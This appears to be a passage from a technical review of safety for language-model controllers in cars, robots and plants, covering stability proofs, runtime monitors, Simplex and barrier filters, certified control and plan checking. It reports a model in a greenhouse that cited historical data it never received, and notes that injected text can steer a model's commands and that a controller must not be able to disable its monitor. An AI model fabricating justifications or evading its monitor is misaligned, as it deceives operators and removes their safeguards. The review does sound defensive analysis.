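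The design can also include approval by a person, if the software waits for it, but approval does not make a bad action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats the need for approval as a matter of autonomy and reversibility as a property of the action. For example, a person can cancel a new target speed within seconds but cannot take back a chemical that a valve has released into a river. Designers might therefore let a language model choose freely among reversible actions and keep irreversible ones outside its action space.

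Limiting each command may also fail to limit their combined effect, as happened when MCAS activated repeatedly. If a language model may shorten the following gap by at most 2 metres per call, 15 calls can reduce a 30-metre gap to zero. The software has to enforce a minimum gap as well as limit each change.

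## Can a loop with a language model in it be shown stable and safe?

A stability proof for a classical loop assumes that the control law stays fixed or changes by a known rule. A language model that sets targets, gains or modes at run time breaks this assumption. Its answers arrive late, and some are missing or wrong. Du and Chan argue that much of the existing theory still applies, because engineers have spent decades running feedback loops over networks with similar faults.

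### The language model as an unreliable network

Du and Chan treat the language model as the slow supervisor described earlier, and each of its faults has a counterpart in network control.

| Fault | Network counterpart | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| The answer takes 2 seconds | Delay | The model chooses a gap for traffic as it was 2 seconds ago |
| The call fails or times out | Lost packet | The car keeps the previous gap |
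| The model writes numbers as tokens | Quantisation (rounding to fixed steps) | A gap in whole metres is up to half a metre off |
| The answer is plausible but wrong | Bounded disturbance | The gap is 5 metres too short |

The car's following loop has a delay margin of 0.65 seconds, so it would become unstable if a model that takes 2 seconds to respond computed the acceleration. Many model calls take longer than 0.65 seconds. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), a small local model took 1 to 2 seconds to reword a robot's instruction, and two large commercial models took about 10 and 17 seconds.

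The same 2-second model can revise the desired gap once a minute, because the inner loop keeps measuring and correcting the gap while the model runs. The software still has to change the target gradually. If the target goes from 30 to 40 metres in one step, the law u = e + 2ė commands 10 m/s² of braking, which is more than the car can produce. If the target moves by 1 metre per second instead, the braking never exceeds 0.4 m/s².

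*From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents that respond to faults in a plant. If the agents produce no safe plan within a time limit, the design passes control to the plant's safety system instead of keeping the old value.

### A template for a stability proof

Let θ* be the ideal parameter and δ the language model's error, so that the model returns θ = θ* + δ. Du and Chan assume that large errors are rare. In slightly simplified notation,

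P(|δ| > ε) ≤ p(ε)

where p(ε) is a known upper limit on the chance of an error larger than ε. They also assume that an error changes the actuator command by at most a fixed multiple of its size, |Δu| ≤ L|δ|. A wrong answer then affects the plant much as a gust of wind would.

Control theorists call a loop input-to-state stable if limited disturbances cause only limited deviations and the effect of the starting state fades. Formally,

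|x(t)| ≤ b(|x(0)|, t) + g(D)

where D is the largest disturbance, b shrinks to zero over time, and g is zero without disturbance and grows with D. Du and Chan's proposal is that if the inner loop has this property with ideal parameters, and the language model's errors obey the probability limit, the whole loop will stay near its target. How near depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls.

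For the car, let the parameter be the desired gap and e the deviation from the ideal gap. An error of δ metres changes the commanded acceleration by δ m/s², so L is 1, and the loop equation becomes

ë + 2ė + e = δ

The car's deviation from the ideal gap is a weighted average of all the model's past errors, plus a starting deviation that fades over time. If the model's choice is never more than 2 metres off, the car ends up within 2 metres of the ideal gap.

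Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each application has to prove the assumptions. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) contains such a theorem for neural controllers updated on a fixed schedule. Every update must meet the theorem's conditions, so a person or program has to check each new controller before it is used.

### Where the template can fail

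The limit |Δu| ≤ L|δ| is reasonable when the model sets a target, but it can fail when the model sets a gain. An error δ in the gain on the deviation e changes the command by δe, which has no fixed limit because it grows with e. If the model sets that gain to −0.5 instead of 1, an error of 1.5, the equation becomes ë + 2ė − 0.5e = 0. The loop is then unstable, and the deviation soon doubles every three seconds.

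The model can also create a second feedback loop, because its inputs reflect its earlier choices. Suppose the ideal gap is 30 metres, the car is at 20, and the model corrects by two and a half times the error, setting the target to 45 metres. A minute later the gap is 15 metres too long, so the model sets the target to 7.5. The inner loop is stable throughout, but the model's errors grow with each call, as they would with any correction more than twice the error. Treating the model's error as a bounded disturbance assumes that this growth doesn't happen.

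Even a valid stability proof may say little about safety, since the car settles just as smoothly at a gap that is too short.

The probability limit applies to each call, so the chance of at least one large error grows with the number of calls. A model that makes a dangerous error in one call out of a thousand, and is called once a minute, makes one about every 17 hours on average.

### How often may the controller switch?

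A language model that chooses modes can also make the loop unstable by switching between modes that are each stable on their own. Eslami and Yu give each mode its own energy-like Lyapunov function, V. V shrinks while the loop stays in one mode, but at a switch the new mode's function may give a higher value for the same state.

Suppose V can grow at most fourfold at a switch and decays at a rate of 0.5 per second in between. After T seconds and N switches,

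V(T) ≤ 4ᴺ · exp(−0.5T) · V(0)

The right-hand side shrinks over time only if N·ln 4 is less than 0.5T. The average time between switches, called the average dwell time, must therefore be more than ln 4/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. The car may switch twice in quick succession to avoid a collision, as long as it switches less often afterwards.

When there are disturbances, barely meeting the minimum time between switches can leave a large error. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) derives a limit on the state itself for that case. If the state can grow fourfold and decays at the same rate of 0.5 per second, switching every 3 seconds limits the disturbances' lasting effect to about 38 times what they could add between two switches. Switching every 4 seconds lowers that limit to about 10 times.

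Eslami and Yu propose enforcing the dwell time with hysteresis, so the mode changes only when a decision score crosses from one threshold to an opposite one. With thresholds at +1.4 and −1.4 and a score that moves by at most 1 per second, switches are at least 2.8 seconds apart. Their proof requires a score that varies smoothly with the state. A single word may flip a language model's preference, so a timer in conventional software is probably more dependable.

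### Adaptation, delay and switching together

A controller may adapt its parameters, wait for an answer and switch modes all at once. Eslami and Yu's main result is that these activities draw on the same stability margin. For the system they simulated, the condition is

λ = γ − L_θρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T_d > 0

where γ is the decay rate within a mode, ρ the speed of adaptation, τ the total delay, ν the growth of V at a switch and T_d the average dwell time. The constants L_θ and β express how much adaptation and delay cost. In the earlier example, if adaptation uses up 0.2 of the decay rate of 0.5, the minimum dwell time rises from 2.8 to 4.6 seconds. If delay uses up another 0.2, it rises to almost 14.

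They tested the condition on a simulated system with two state variables and two modes.

| Contribution to λ, per second | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate within a mode | +0.609 | +0.609 |
| Adaptation | −0.120 | −2.800 |
| Delay (0.03 s and 0.20 s) | −0.075 | −0.500 |
| Switching (every 4 s and every 0.4 s) | −0.197 | −1.971 |
| Total, λ | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The first run settled and the second diverged, as predicted. However, the two cases are too far apart to test closely where the boundary lies. In the second run, adaptation alone uses more than four times the available margin.

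A separate simulation without adaptation comes closer to testing the stability boundary. The theory predicts a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds, but the paper reports the observed boundary as near 1.2 seconds in the text and near 1.35 in a caption. A dwell time that guarantees stability should not be shorter than the observed boundary, so 1.2 would support the theory and 1.35 would contradict it. The prediction rests on a decay rate of 0.609, which Eslami and Yu took from one mode without its delayed feedback term. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the slowest decay rate is only about 0.10, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

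The condition also allows very little delay. Because β is 2.5 in this system, a total delay of 0.24 seconds uses up the whole margin. Eslami and Yu count every delay toward this total, including the time taken to choose a goal, so a language model that needs 2 seconds would fail the condition even if all it did was change a target once a minute. Such a loop may still be stable, but this theorem can't certify it, and Du and Chan's slow supervisor would need a different proof.

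None of these simulations included a language model. Eslami and Yu include a term for ambiguity in language but set it to zero. They also acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for language models.

### Has anyone measured the error bound?

Du and Chan's template depends on a bound on the language model's error, but they say that this error is "not yet a bounded disturbance". A language model can assign high probability to a wrong output, so its error rate can't be inferred from its output probabilities. Du and Chan also found that no existing benchmark, including those for language-guided driving, measures whether a loop stays stable when the language model makes mistakes.

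For some decisions, it is unclear what to measure. A gap can be 5 metres too short, but there is no obvious distance between "follow" and "emergency stop", or between two written plans. Du and Chan themselves ask what the quantisation error of a sentence would be.

Some researchers think the most direct route to a bound is conformal prediction, the statistical method mentioned earlier for neural networks. Most published tests instead measure how often a system completes its task. These results can't be used to calculate p(ε), but they show how irregular the errors are.

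### One word can change the outcome

Watts and Cui tested the vision-language-action models π0 and π0.5 in simulation. They changed one detail of an instruction at a time and ran each version on a fixed set of scenes, usually 72 times for π0 and 50 times for π0.5.

| Model | Instruction | Success | Changed instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
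| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | The same without "purple" | 8% |

Watts and Cui were looking for large differences, so these pairs are not typical. They compared 426 pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they would expect about 21 significant results by chance. But chance cannot explain a difference of 98 percentage points over 50 runs each. The version of π0 they used had even been trained on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

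A less selective test used requests from 37 people, who watched a video of each task and asked for it in their own words. π0 succeeded in 23% of runs with their phrases and 36% with the benchmark's standard instructions, although there were only 12 standard instructions. This sensitivity to wording also matters when one language model writes subgoals for another, as in Hi Robot, because the first model's choice of noun could decide whether the robot does the job.

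The language part of the model may understand the request even when the model fails to carry it out. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a standard instruction with a paraphrase under identical conditions. Replacing one internal feature in the paraphrased run raised the paired success rate from 60% to 96%. The language part had preserved the correct task, but the part that generates actions had mishandled it. An assessor therefore can't rely on asking a model whether two instructions mean the same thing.

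Insensitivity to wording can also be a bad sign, because the robot may be ignoring its instructions and would then presumably ignore a request to stop. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing cut the success rate of a two-armed robot running the π0.5 policy by 64% relative to normal instructions, and random words cut it by 91%. Another policy, ACT, lost less than 1% under paraphrasing and barely changed in the other language tests, apparently because it ignored the instruction.

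The result also depends on the type of test. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that one model ranked second for general robustness but fifth when its instructions were paraphrased. It warns that a single score for language robustness would depend substantially on how the test changed the wording.

### The same input can give different answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answer repeatable.

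*Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs for identical inputs, even at temperature zero. One cause is batching, in which the provider processes several customers' requests together. Batching can change the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. A tiny rounding difference is enough to change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens, and because later tokens depend on earlier ones, the answers can diverge completely.

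Suppliers may also replace the model or its low-level software without telling customers. This is more serious for a certified controller, because the evidence would then describe a component no longer in use. The wide gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same simulated robot shows how much a change of model can matter. *Belief-State Engine* reduced the problem by using fixed model versions where suppliers offered them and by running the methods it compared on the same day. It also repeated the experiments with a model whose weights are public, which an operator can store and run without the supplier.

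There is little direct evidence on how such variation affects a control loop. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) compared a language model with a fixed formula for adjusting two parameters in a simulation of loneliness. The language model made inconsistent decisions in similar states, and its results varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.025 against 0.020. It also did slightly worse than leaving the parameters alone. The comparison was not quite fair, because the formula could change each parameter by at most 0.05 per update while the language model had no such limit. The results are also weak evidence about machines, because they come from a social simulation.

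### Errors in plants

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) let GPT-4o set the heater and fan of a real greenhouse about half a metre wide. The temperature changed slowly enough that the model's delay mattered little, and all versions of the controller followed the target temperature, though some oscillated near it. In one case, the model was supposed to consult past data before heating the greenhouse from 28.4 to 31 °C. The lookup failed, but the model still answered, setting the heater to 75% and turning on the fan, which cools the greenhouse. Its explanation cited historical data it had never received.

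The inner loop can keep its old value when a call visibly fails, but here the lookup failed and the loop still received a normal-looking command. In Du and Chan's terms, a lost packet had become a disturbance. Software outside the model would have to detect the failed lookup and reject the model's answer.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) used language-model agents to control a larger plant that dries air for an industrial test chamber. The agents changed the plant's settings through software that limited each change, and they brought the controlled variable into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. Two failures in 14 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 43%, and missing the range is not necessarily dangerous.

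In a separate test on recorded data, Joo and Kim gave four models a detailed description of the plant, and the models avoided the most tempting misjudgement about 20 percentage points more often. An error rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with, and editing the plant description could invalidate it.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated 20 fault scenarios in a chemical plant. The plant stopped in 18 of them without an agent, and in 13 when a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, acted without any check on its proposals. Independent safety functions could shut the plant down, so a stop mainly means lost production, and the number of stops is a poor measure of how dangerous the model's commands were.

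Anyone who can insert text into a model's input may be able to steer the commands the model issues, and an error rate measured on ordinary inputs may not hold under deliberate attack.

Engineers do not need to measure the model's error if conventional software limits its effect. Suppose the software accepts only target gaps between 30 and 60 metres and changes the target slowly. The actual gap in the car example is a weighted average of past targets, so it also stays between 30 and 60 metres once the starting deviation has faded, whatever the model outputs. This requires the vehicle ahead to hold a steady speed, as in the original proof, and 30 metres to be safe in all permitted conditions. If ice calls for 60 metres, the software must either impose that minimum on dry roads too or detect ice reliably without depending on the language model.

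## Can a simpler component with the last word contain an unverified controller?

Software that accepts only target gaps between 30 and 60 metres limits the commands a language model can issue, but does not account for traffic. If the vehicle ahead hits a wall, a car following 30 metres behind it at 20 m/s will crash too, because it needs 33 metres to stop. Runtime assurance goes further by having a trusted monitor compare each command with the current state of the plant and overrule any that would make an accident unavoidable.

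### The Simplex architecture

Most versions of runtime assurance follow Simplex, an architecture that *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 1997. An untrusted controller runs the plant while a monitor checks its commands. If a command fails the check, a switching rule hands the plant to a simple backup controller. Engineers certify the monitor and the backup in advance. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among its early uses.

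According to *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, the Boeing 777 has a similar design. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The untrusted controller can be a neural network, a language model or a human pilot, because the monitor examines only the plant's state and the controller's commands. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that safety verification therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. But they warn that engineers still need some confidence in the untrusted controller.

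ASTM F3269 is the aviation industry standard for this architecture. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021. Under the standard, developers surround the untrusted part, called the "complex function", with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. They can then put most of their assurance work into these surrounding parts.

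### The braking calculation

A monitor that checks only whether the safety rule holds now will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but cannot brake in time. The monitor has to keep the plant inside the recoverable set, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as the states from which the backup controller can keep the plant in that set forever.

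Suppose the car approaches a broken-down lorry, and the backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². The recoverable set is then every state in which the distance d to the lorry is at least the braking distance v²/12, which is 33.3 metres at 20 m/s.

A monitor that waited for 33.3 metres would still be late, because it checks only once per cycle, here every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the untrusted controller accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole cycle:

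- distance covered in the cycle: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
- speed at the end of the cycle: 20.2 m/s
- braking distance from that speed: 20.2²/12 = 34.00 m
- total: 36.01 m

The monitor must therefore intervene if the lorry is closer than about 36 metres. At 36.5 metres it can let the command through. A tenth of a second later the car is 34.5 metres away, and another cycle of acceleration would require 36.7 metres, so the backup controller brakes and the car stops half a metre from the lorry.

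This assumes perfect sensors and instant brakes. The table shows how the threshold at 20 m/s moves under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Monitor must intervene at |
|---|---|
| Exact measurements, instant brakes, dry road | 36.0 m |
| Sensor may overestimate the distance by 1 m | 37.0 m |
| Sensor may also underestimate the speed by 0.5 m/s | 38.8 m |
| Exact measurements, but brakes take 0.3 s to respond | 42.1 m |
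| Exact measurements, instant brakes, wet road (3 m/s²) | 70.0 m |

A monitor that always used the wet-road braking distance would be safe, but on a dry road it would start braking at almost twice the necessary distance.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A switch is easy to analyse, but it takes the car from accelerating to full braking in one cycle. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the untrusted controller may accelerate again and trigger another intervention. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators and disturb passengers. A latched switch avoids rapid switching back and forth by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition holds.

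A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It uses a barrier certificate h, which is at least zero in the safe states, to limit commands during operation. The filter permits only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −k·h(x)

where f gives the plant's motion under command u, ∇h is the gradient of h, and k is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all, so the plant cannot cross it.

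Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the untrusted controller wanted:

minimise |u − u_wanted|² subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −k·h(x) and the actuator limits

If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, this is a small quadratic program, which a computer can often solve within each control cycle.

For the car, the barrier function from the earlier proof still works: B = d − v²/12. With u now standing for acceleration, dB/dt = −v(1 + u/6), and the barrier condition becomes

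u ≤ 6(kB/v − 1)

The filter passes on the untrusted controller's requested acceleration or this limit, whichever is lower. The table gives the limit at 20 m/s for two values of k, with a requested acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Distance to the lorry | Highest acceleration, k = 1 per second | Highest acceleration, k = 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2.0 m/s² | No restriction |
| 50 m | −1.0 m/s² | No restriction |
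| 40 m | −4.0 m/s² | No restriction |
| 36 m | −5.2 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 35 m | −5.5 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

With k = 1, the filter brakes early and smoothly but interferes at distances where there is still no danger. With k = 10, it leaves the controller alone until about 36 metres and then brakes almost as abruptly as the switch. The distances agree because k = 10 allows B to lose at most its whole value in one 0.1-second cycle. (The barrier condition assumes continuous correction, so a real filter needs a small extra margin for the time between cycles.)

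The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function, because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the command u. B works because it includes the braking limit, so full braking always satisfies the condition.

Du and Chan recommend placing a certified filter of this type between the actuators and any language model or vision-language-action model. The filter needs no bound on the model's error.

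### Shields and predictive filters

Reinforcement-learning researchers often call a runtime-assurance mechanism a shield, especially when it also operates during training. Many shields work with a short list of actions and remove the unsafe ones. Suppose the car is 35.6 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake. Accelerating for one cycle requires 36.0 metres, but holding speed requires 35.3, so the shield removes acceleration and lets the policy choose between the other two actions.

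A shield can prevent crashes while the policy is still exploring, which makes training on a real machine less dangerous. It can also hide a bad policy. If the reward does not penalise blocked actions, training does not discourage the policy from proposing them. The policy may then be unsafe without the shield, so an assessor should treat the two as one system.

Predictive safety filters do more of the calculation during operation. Before passing on a command, the filter searches for a sequence of later commands that would bring the plant to a known safe state, such as a standstill. If it finds one, it passes on the command and stores the sequence. Otherwise it carries out the sequence it stored in the previous cycle.

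For the car, this method gives the same answer as the braking formula. It is more useful for a plant with many state variables, where engineers may be unable to calculate the recoverable set in advance. However, Hobbs and colleagues note that its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the recovery takes longer.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. The software checks the backup's proposed recovery before relying on it, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety guarantee still depends on the aircraft moving as the model predicts.

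### Four conditions for the guarantee

All these methods depend on the same conditions:

- Someone can write the hazard as a condition on the state, such as "the distance to the obstacle reaches zero".
- The system measures that state, with a known limit on the error.
- Engineers know a recoverable set, or the software can work out during operation whether a state is recoverable.
- The plant has a safe fallback that the backup controller can reach.

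The last condition depends heavily on the plant. A car can usually stop, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe. An aeroplane needs to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace. They suggest a set of safe orbits for spacecraft.

The untrusted controller must also be unable to disable the monitor. *S3A* puts the monitor and backup on a separate chip, so malware in the main computer cannot reach them. The same separation would make sense for a language-model agent that can write and run code. The monitor can still fail for other reasons, so the safety case must include its failure probability.

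### A fielded case: ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over from the pilot, who was the untrusted controller in this case, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

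Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain data. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft to wings level and pulling up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither web page is dated, so one count may be older. Both organisations helped to develop the system.

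The laboratory says flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The counts of saves do not give a success rate, because they leave out aircraft that crashed with the system installed. Even so, individual cases such as the 2016 recovery are strong evidence that a monitor with authority over the controls can save lives.

The designers ranked doing no harm first among their requirements, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided that a recovery begun less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not count as a nuisance.

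The same caution limits the protection Auto GCAS provides. The system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre, or if a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery.

The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its F/A-18E/F fighters, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026). Older aircraft are harder to adapt. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls and need a special computer and new wiring before the system can command them (FlightGlobal, *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, 2026).

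Auto GCAS satisfies the four conditions unusually well because the ground does not move, its shape is mapped, and the recovery manoeuvre is the same every time. A car, by contrast, has to avoid people and vehicles that are not on any map.

### Certified control

Chow and colleagues argue that ordinary monitors are not enough for self-driving cars. Simplex treats the measured state as given, but the hardest part of self-driving is perception, working out from sensor data where the road and the obstacles are. If the monitor gets its distance measurements from the same neural network as the main controller, both will have the wrong distance when the network misses a lorry.

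The monitor could have its own, simpler perception system. Chow and colleagues reject this because they want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound (it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions), and they claim that a conventional monitor cannot be all three.

Snow illustrates the conflict because LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, also detects snowflakes. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the readings are close, it can miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snow. Software that filters out the snow could resolve this, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify. The argument is informal, and a sensor unaffected by snow would weaken this example.

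One proposed remedy, certified control, requires the main controller to send a certificate with every command. The certificate contains the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller cannot invent them. The monitor only has to check this evidence, which is often much easier than finding it.

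To drive straight ahead, the controller sends the monitor a certificate made up of LiDAR points that lie beyond the stopping distance and cover the whole lane without large gaps. Each point shows that a laser pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. The controller may use any algorithm, however complex, to discard reflections from snowflakes. If it mistakenly discards reflections from a fallen branch, a gap remains and the monitor rejects the certificate.

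Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted a clear path through the confetti and rejected certificates that left out the cables. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the part of the controller that prepared the evidence.

The permitted gap determines what the monitor can miss. One setting rules out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. This is enough to detect a car but not a motorcycle. At 36 metres, the distance in the braking example, the same angle corresponds to about 34 cm, and a pedestrian seen from the side can be narrower. A smaller gap requires more LiDAR points and checking time. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same shape.

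Camera evidence proved weaker. For lane keeping, the monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed image. On recorded drives, it caught several mistakes by openpilot, an open-source driving system. But it also rejected certificates when paint had faded or other cars hid the markings, so it did not fully meet the team's standard of honesty. Chow and colleagues argue that the monitor only exposes how poor the evidence is, and that autonomous cars may need better road markings.

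Certified control also requires the controller to produce a certificate containing evidence that its proposed action is safe. A vision-language-action model doesn't produce one, so engineers would have to add a component that does. If the monitor rejects a certificate, the car still needs a safe fallback.

### Checking a language model's plan

When a language model writes a plan, software can check the whole plan against a set of rules before the machine moves. Many of these rules concern order, such as "close the valve before opening the tank". Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

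Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, built a system that works in five steps:

1. A language model translates the user's rules from English into logical formulas.
2. A human expert reviews the formulas and sends wrong ones back.
3. The language model writes a plan.
4. Conventional verification software checks the plan against the formulas.
5. If a step breaks a rule, the software reports the step and the rule to the model, which writes a complete new plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches a limit, typically 20 attempts.

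If a task seems too hard for the model, the system first divides it into smaller ones.

In one example, a driver starts in city A and has to reach F and G, but must visit C and D before G. The model's first plan was A, B, C, B, F, G, which missed D. After the software reported the violation, the model added a detour through A and E to D, and the new plan passed.

Xu and colleagues write the rule as G(¬g U (c ∧ d)), where G means "always", U means "until", and each lowercase letter means that the driver has reached that city. The formula is slightly stricter than the English sentence because it requires visits to C and D even if the driver never goes to G. This doesn't matter here, since G is one of the destinations, but in another task it would reject valid plans. An expert reviewer could easily overlook such a difference, and a formula that was too loose would let dangerous plans through.

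The team tested the system on 50 navigation problems and 50 problems in which a robot arm rearranges blocks. With GPT-4o, it solved more problems than versions that made only one attempt, gave the model no explanation of its mistakes, or did not divide hard tasks. A single attempt almost never produced a valid plan when there were many blocks. The full system also solved fewer problems as the number of blocks rose from 5 to 13. GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, so newer models would probably find valid plans more often.

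The system guarantees that any plan it releases satisfies the formulas, but not that it will find a plan. The missing guarantee matters more for a car approaching a lorry than for a robot arm, which can wait while the model tries again.

The check also assumes that every action has its stated effect. A formula can require that a block be clear before the arm lifts it, but it will not stop the arm from knocking over a tower on the way, as happened with GPT-6 Astra in simulation. The machine therefore still needs a monitor while it carries out the plan.

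*SafeOrchestrate* (2026) applies checks while a language model operates connected devices. It was more reliable than the model alone, especially on tasks that involved several devices or a fixed order. Most of the test tasks included no safety constraints, and the paper demonstrates how the system handles them on only one worked example, so the results are stronger evidence of better task performance than of safety.

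*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests that language models could also help build monitors by drafting rules or predicting what will happen next, while the monitor remains formal software. If a prediction is unreliable, the monitor discards it and applies its ordinary rules. This keeps the language model out of the trusted part of the system, provided someone checks the rules it drafts.

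### Hazards that no formula captures

A household robot cleaning a bathroom might pour bleach into a bucket that already contains an acidic cleaner, releasing toxic chlorine gas. The arm hits nothing, every joint stays within its limits, and the plan may satisfy every rule about the order of steps. A barrier function on the robot's position or a temporal formula about the steps would miss the danger unless someone had anticipated it.

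Engineers can add a rule against mixing the two liquids, but the monitor then needs a way to identify what is in each bottle. If it relies on the main controller's camera system to read the labels, it has the same problem as the car that misses the lorry. The rule also doesn't cover other hazards, such as a metal bowl in a microwave or a heater under a curtain. The more kinds of request a robot accepts, the less likely it is that anyone has listed every hazard.

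A second language model could review each plan for dangers that nobody wrote down. It might well catch the danger from the bleach, but it is also unverified and may miss the same things as the first model. It can add protection, but it cannot serve as the trusted monitor in the safety case. Restricting the robot's tasks and materials, for example by keeping the cleaning chemicals in a cupboard it cannot open, makes the robot less flexible but its safety easier to defend.

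## Does a human power of override make a system safe?

The best argument for human override is that people can apply general knowledge to situations nobody specified. A person standing beside the household robot would probably stop it before it poured bleach onto an acidic cleaner, even if no engineer had written a rule about either liquid. Override also seems to keep responsibility clear, because a known person could have stopped the machine.

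The Boeing 737 MAX shows the value and limits of override. The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, another crew on the same aircraft faced the same kind of false sensor reading. They switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 had the same switches but lost control. Override works only if the operator notices the problem, understands it and acts in time, and if the controls really take authority away from the machine.

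### How long does a takeover take?

Most measurements of human override come from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. In one analysis of 520 cases that it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than the average, so a warning timed for the average driver is too short for many others.

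The table converts these times into distances for the car travelling at 20 m/s.

| Interval | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.72 s | 54 m |
| Warning time most often tested | 7 s | 140 m |
| Longest warning time recommended in the studies listed | 15 s | 300 m |
| Average takeover time in the slowest study | 19.79 s | 396 m |

The car travels 54 metres before the average driver begins to respond. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 33 metres, so the car needs about 88 metres to stop. To give a 7-second warning, the car must predict 140 metres in advance that the driver will need to take over. It can do that at the edge of a mapped area, but not when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

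Real cars may give much less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes two cars that issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in that time. However, Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms.

The danger doesn't end when a person first takes the controls. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment in which people who took over from automatic steering swerved further around an obstacle, and came closer to hitting it, than people who had been steering all along.

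### Noticing a failure without a warning

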